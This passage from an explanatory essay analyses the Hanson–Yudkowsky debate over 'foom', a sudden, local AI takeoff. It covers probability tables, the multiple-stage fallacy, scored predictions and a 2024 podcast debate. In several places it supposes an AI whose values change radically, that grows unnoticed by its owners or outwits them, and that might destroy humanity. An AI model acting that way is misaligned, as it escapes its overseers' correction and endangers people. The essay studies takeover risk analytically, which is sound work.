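| Its values change radically | 30% | 60% |
| Its owners don't notice in time | 30% | 70% |
| **All six** | **0.018%** | **1.0%** |

Multiplying the probabilities in the first column gives odds of about one in 5,600. Multiplying those in the second gives one in a hundred, although the first condition is no more likely there. The second method is correct because the conditions affect one another. For example, an advance in an AI's general ability to learn would be both lumpy and broad, and a very fast rise would need to stay secret for only a short time.

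Only the first three conditions on the list concern foom itself, a sudden local rise, and their combined probability is 0.4 percent in the first column and 3 percent in the second. The other three concern whether the rise would be disastrous. Hanson's 2008 estimate of below 1 percent did not require the AI's values to change, so his lower figure in 2023 is not evidence that he had become more sceptical of foom.

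Yudkowsky had objected in 2013 to counting conditions against only one side. He was about to defend his view through a long series of points and counterpoints, and worried that readers would think the argument could fail at any step. Rival views might look simpler, he wrote, only because nobody had examined them at the same length. He argued that negating any argument for an explosion produces an argument against one, and that these negations have to be plausible too. He later called multiplying probabilities through a long list of stages the "multiple-stage fallacy".

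His objection applies to anyone who compares foom with one detailed alternative. Suppose a peaceful, shared rise needs five things to go right, such as similar designs and quick copying, and each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it. The whole scenario then has only a 17 percent chance. But Hanson needed only to show that foom was unlikely, and foom fails if any of its necessary conditions fails. Hanson's method is therefore sound as long as the conditions are necessary and he judges each one in light of the others. The need for secrecy is the most doubtful, because a project doesn't have to keep its discovery secret if others can't copy it before the rise is over.

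The comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* show how easily the stages get mixed up. Shapira had answered several of Hanson's conditions by arguing that a superintelligence could build its own economy and easily coordinate itself. One commenter replied that a single dominant AI exists only after it has foomed, so its superior intelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth. This is right, and it applies to locality too, since a superintelligence's ability to do without the human economy doesn't explain how it got ahead of other AIs. Another commenter answered that developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities during training. If so, owners might miss the early growth without being outwitted.

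### Hanson the gradualist

While Hanson and Yudkowsky were adding distinctions, many readers still thought simply that Yudkowsky expected a fast change and Hanson a slow one. Discussing the ebook, a writer at the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, saying that a superintelligence, if it came at all, would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner" and not in a sudden foom with a huge advantage for the first mover. This treats gradual change as shared and sudden change as local, and omits the possibility of a change that is both sudden and shared.

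The wiki page *Industrial Revolution* reproduces a similar summary by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In his account, Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with various people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries. Alexander was right that Hanson expected many inventors and a long wait. But in Hanson's model, those earlier revolutions led to new eras in which the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as before.

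Hanson's later forecasts show the difference. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning. He added to his earlier evidence against lumpy progress by arguing that no academic field looks lumpy when measured by the number of citations each paper receives. In an article on TheBlaze, he gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. But he expected the world to change more in the five years after its arrival than in the previous three hundred, with the economy doubling every few months or faster.

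This is a gradual approach followed by an extremely fast change. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a restatement in which the transition itself lasts about a decade, and another transition, to still faster growth, might follow within a year or two.

Definitions of foom also combined the claims. The LessWrong wiki already described a hard takeoff as both fast and local. The description of a podcast by Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, defines foom as a sudden superintelligence that can improve itself quickly and might destroy humanity in pursuit of its goals. This definition adds danger to speed and feedback, and only implies locality, by suggesting that there is one such system. A listener who hears that Hanson is sceptical of foom in this sense can't tell which of the claims he doubts.

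### Scoring the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, tries to settle whose predictions had been better. It defines foom as a rapid, localised increase in an AI's intelligence caused by the AI recursively improving itself, which combines all three claims. Nobody could score that directly in 2023, so the post uses smaller predictions from the ebook on which there was already strong evidence, and compares how surprised each man's readers would have been by what happened.

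Overall, it concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though someone who weighed the topics differently might call it about even or say Hanson did much better. The table lists five of the predictions, each worded so that Yudkowsky agrees with it, and the part of the foom debate each one relates to.

| Prediction | Scored for | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to AI | Yudkowsky | Content and architecture |
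| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky | Hanson's main route to fast growth |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Locality |
| Improvements in one project won't help others much | Hanson | Locality |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Speed of one system |

On locality alone, Hanson clearly wins. Most developers were using the Transformer by then, so an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely transferred learning from one network to another. They could sometimes even average the learned values of two image generators that shared a design and training data to get a working blend of both. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concedes that people, not the AIs themselves, were making these exchanges, which leaves Yudkowsky's claim about trade between self-improving AIs partly untested.

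How fast a single system could improve is much less settled. The case for Hanson is that AI advanced after 2012 by running mostly old methods on far more hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the boom, ran on graphics chips that let its authors train a much larger network in a week. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in AI training doubled about every six months. An AI that needs this much hardware can't become superintelligent overnight on a machine in a basement, but it could still improve quickly in a large data centre. Anthropic has also since credited much of its models' recent progress to better algorithms. This item therefore favours Hanson less clearly than it did in 2023.

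The five don't test whether AI speeds up its own improvement or whether Hanson's forecast for the whole economy is right. Later measurements at AI companies support the idea of feedback but don't show that it leads to an explosion. Capable AI arrived before emulations, which counts against the route Hanson thought most likely, but in his model the next era of growth doesn't have to begin with emulations.

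Scoring the claims separately puts Hanson ahead on locality and leaves the other two largely open. His small overall lead comes mostly from the two items about sharing. Yudkowsky's two points come from questions about what kind of AI would work, which are important but aren't part of the definition of foom. Hanson's very late date for human-level AI would count heavily against him on a wider scorecard, but it concerns when the change begins. He could be badly wrong about that and still be right about how widely people share the gains.

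### Hanson and Shapira in 2024

Shapira debated Hanson for two hours in 2024 on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, hoping to add a final chapter to the 2008 exchange. He wanted to find the beliefs that, if changed, would change one side's conclusion. He later published excerpts with arguments he hadn't thought of during the debate.

Hanson and Shapira began with how to measure progress in AI. Hanson looked at the share of paid work that computers do, and said it was "not at all crazy" to think people would still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira looked at how many kinds of problem AI could handle and how well. The two measures can differ widely, since an AI can master a skill years before firms reorganise to use it. But this part of the debate concerned when human-level AI would arrive, and settling that would not show how unevenly people would share the gains.

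Hanson and Shapira came closer to locality when they discussed culture. Hanson thought human culture ranked with natural selection and brains as one of the great processes that find better designs, because people had large brains for a very long time before their progress took off. Shapira considered culture an improvement to brains, much like writing. Hanson sees innovation as both inventing things and spreading them, and thinks the spreading usually matters more.

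Shapira replied in his written comments that an idea would spread through one giant AI in under a millisecond, so by Hanson's own account of growth, such an AI should improve enormously fast. He also questioned Hanson's remark that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow much faster than the whole. Apes and horses have not shared in human growth, he wrote, so the "world" that grows together includes only those who are useful to one another or care about one another.

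The point about apes and horses is a serious reason to worry about what happens to people in any AI economy, including one with thousands of competing AIs. It doesn't show that one AI would leave the others behind, because the AIs might remain useful to one another. The point about instant spreading bears on locality, but it works best for an AI that already produces more good ideas than everyone else combined. Until then, most new ideas come from outside that AI, and a rival can spread them through its own system just as quickly.
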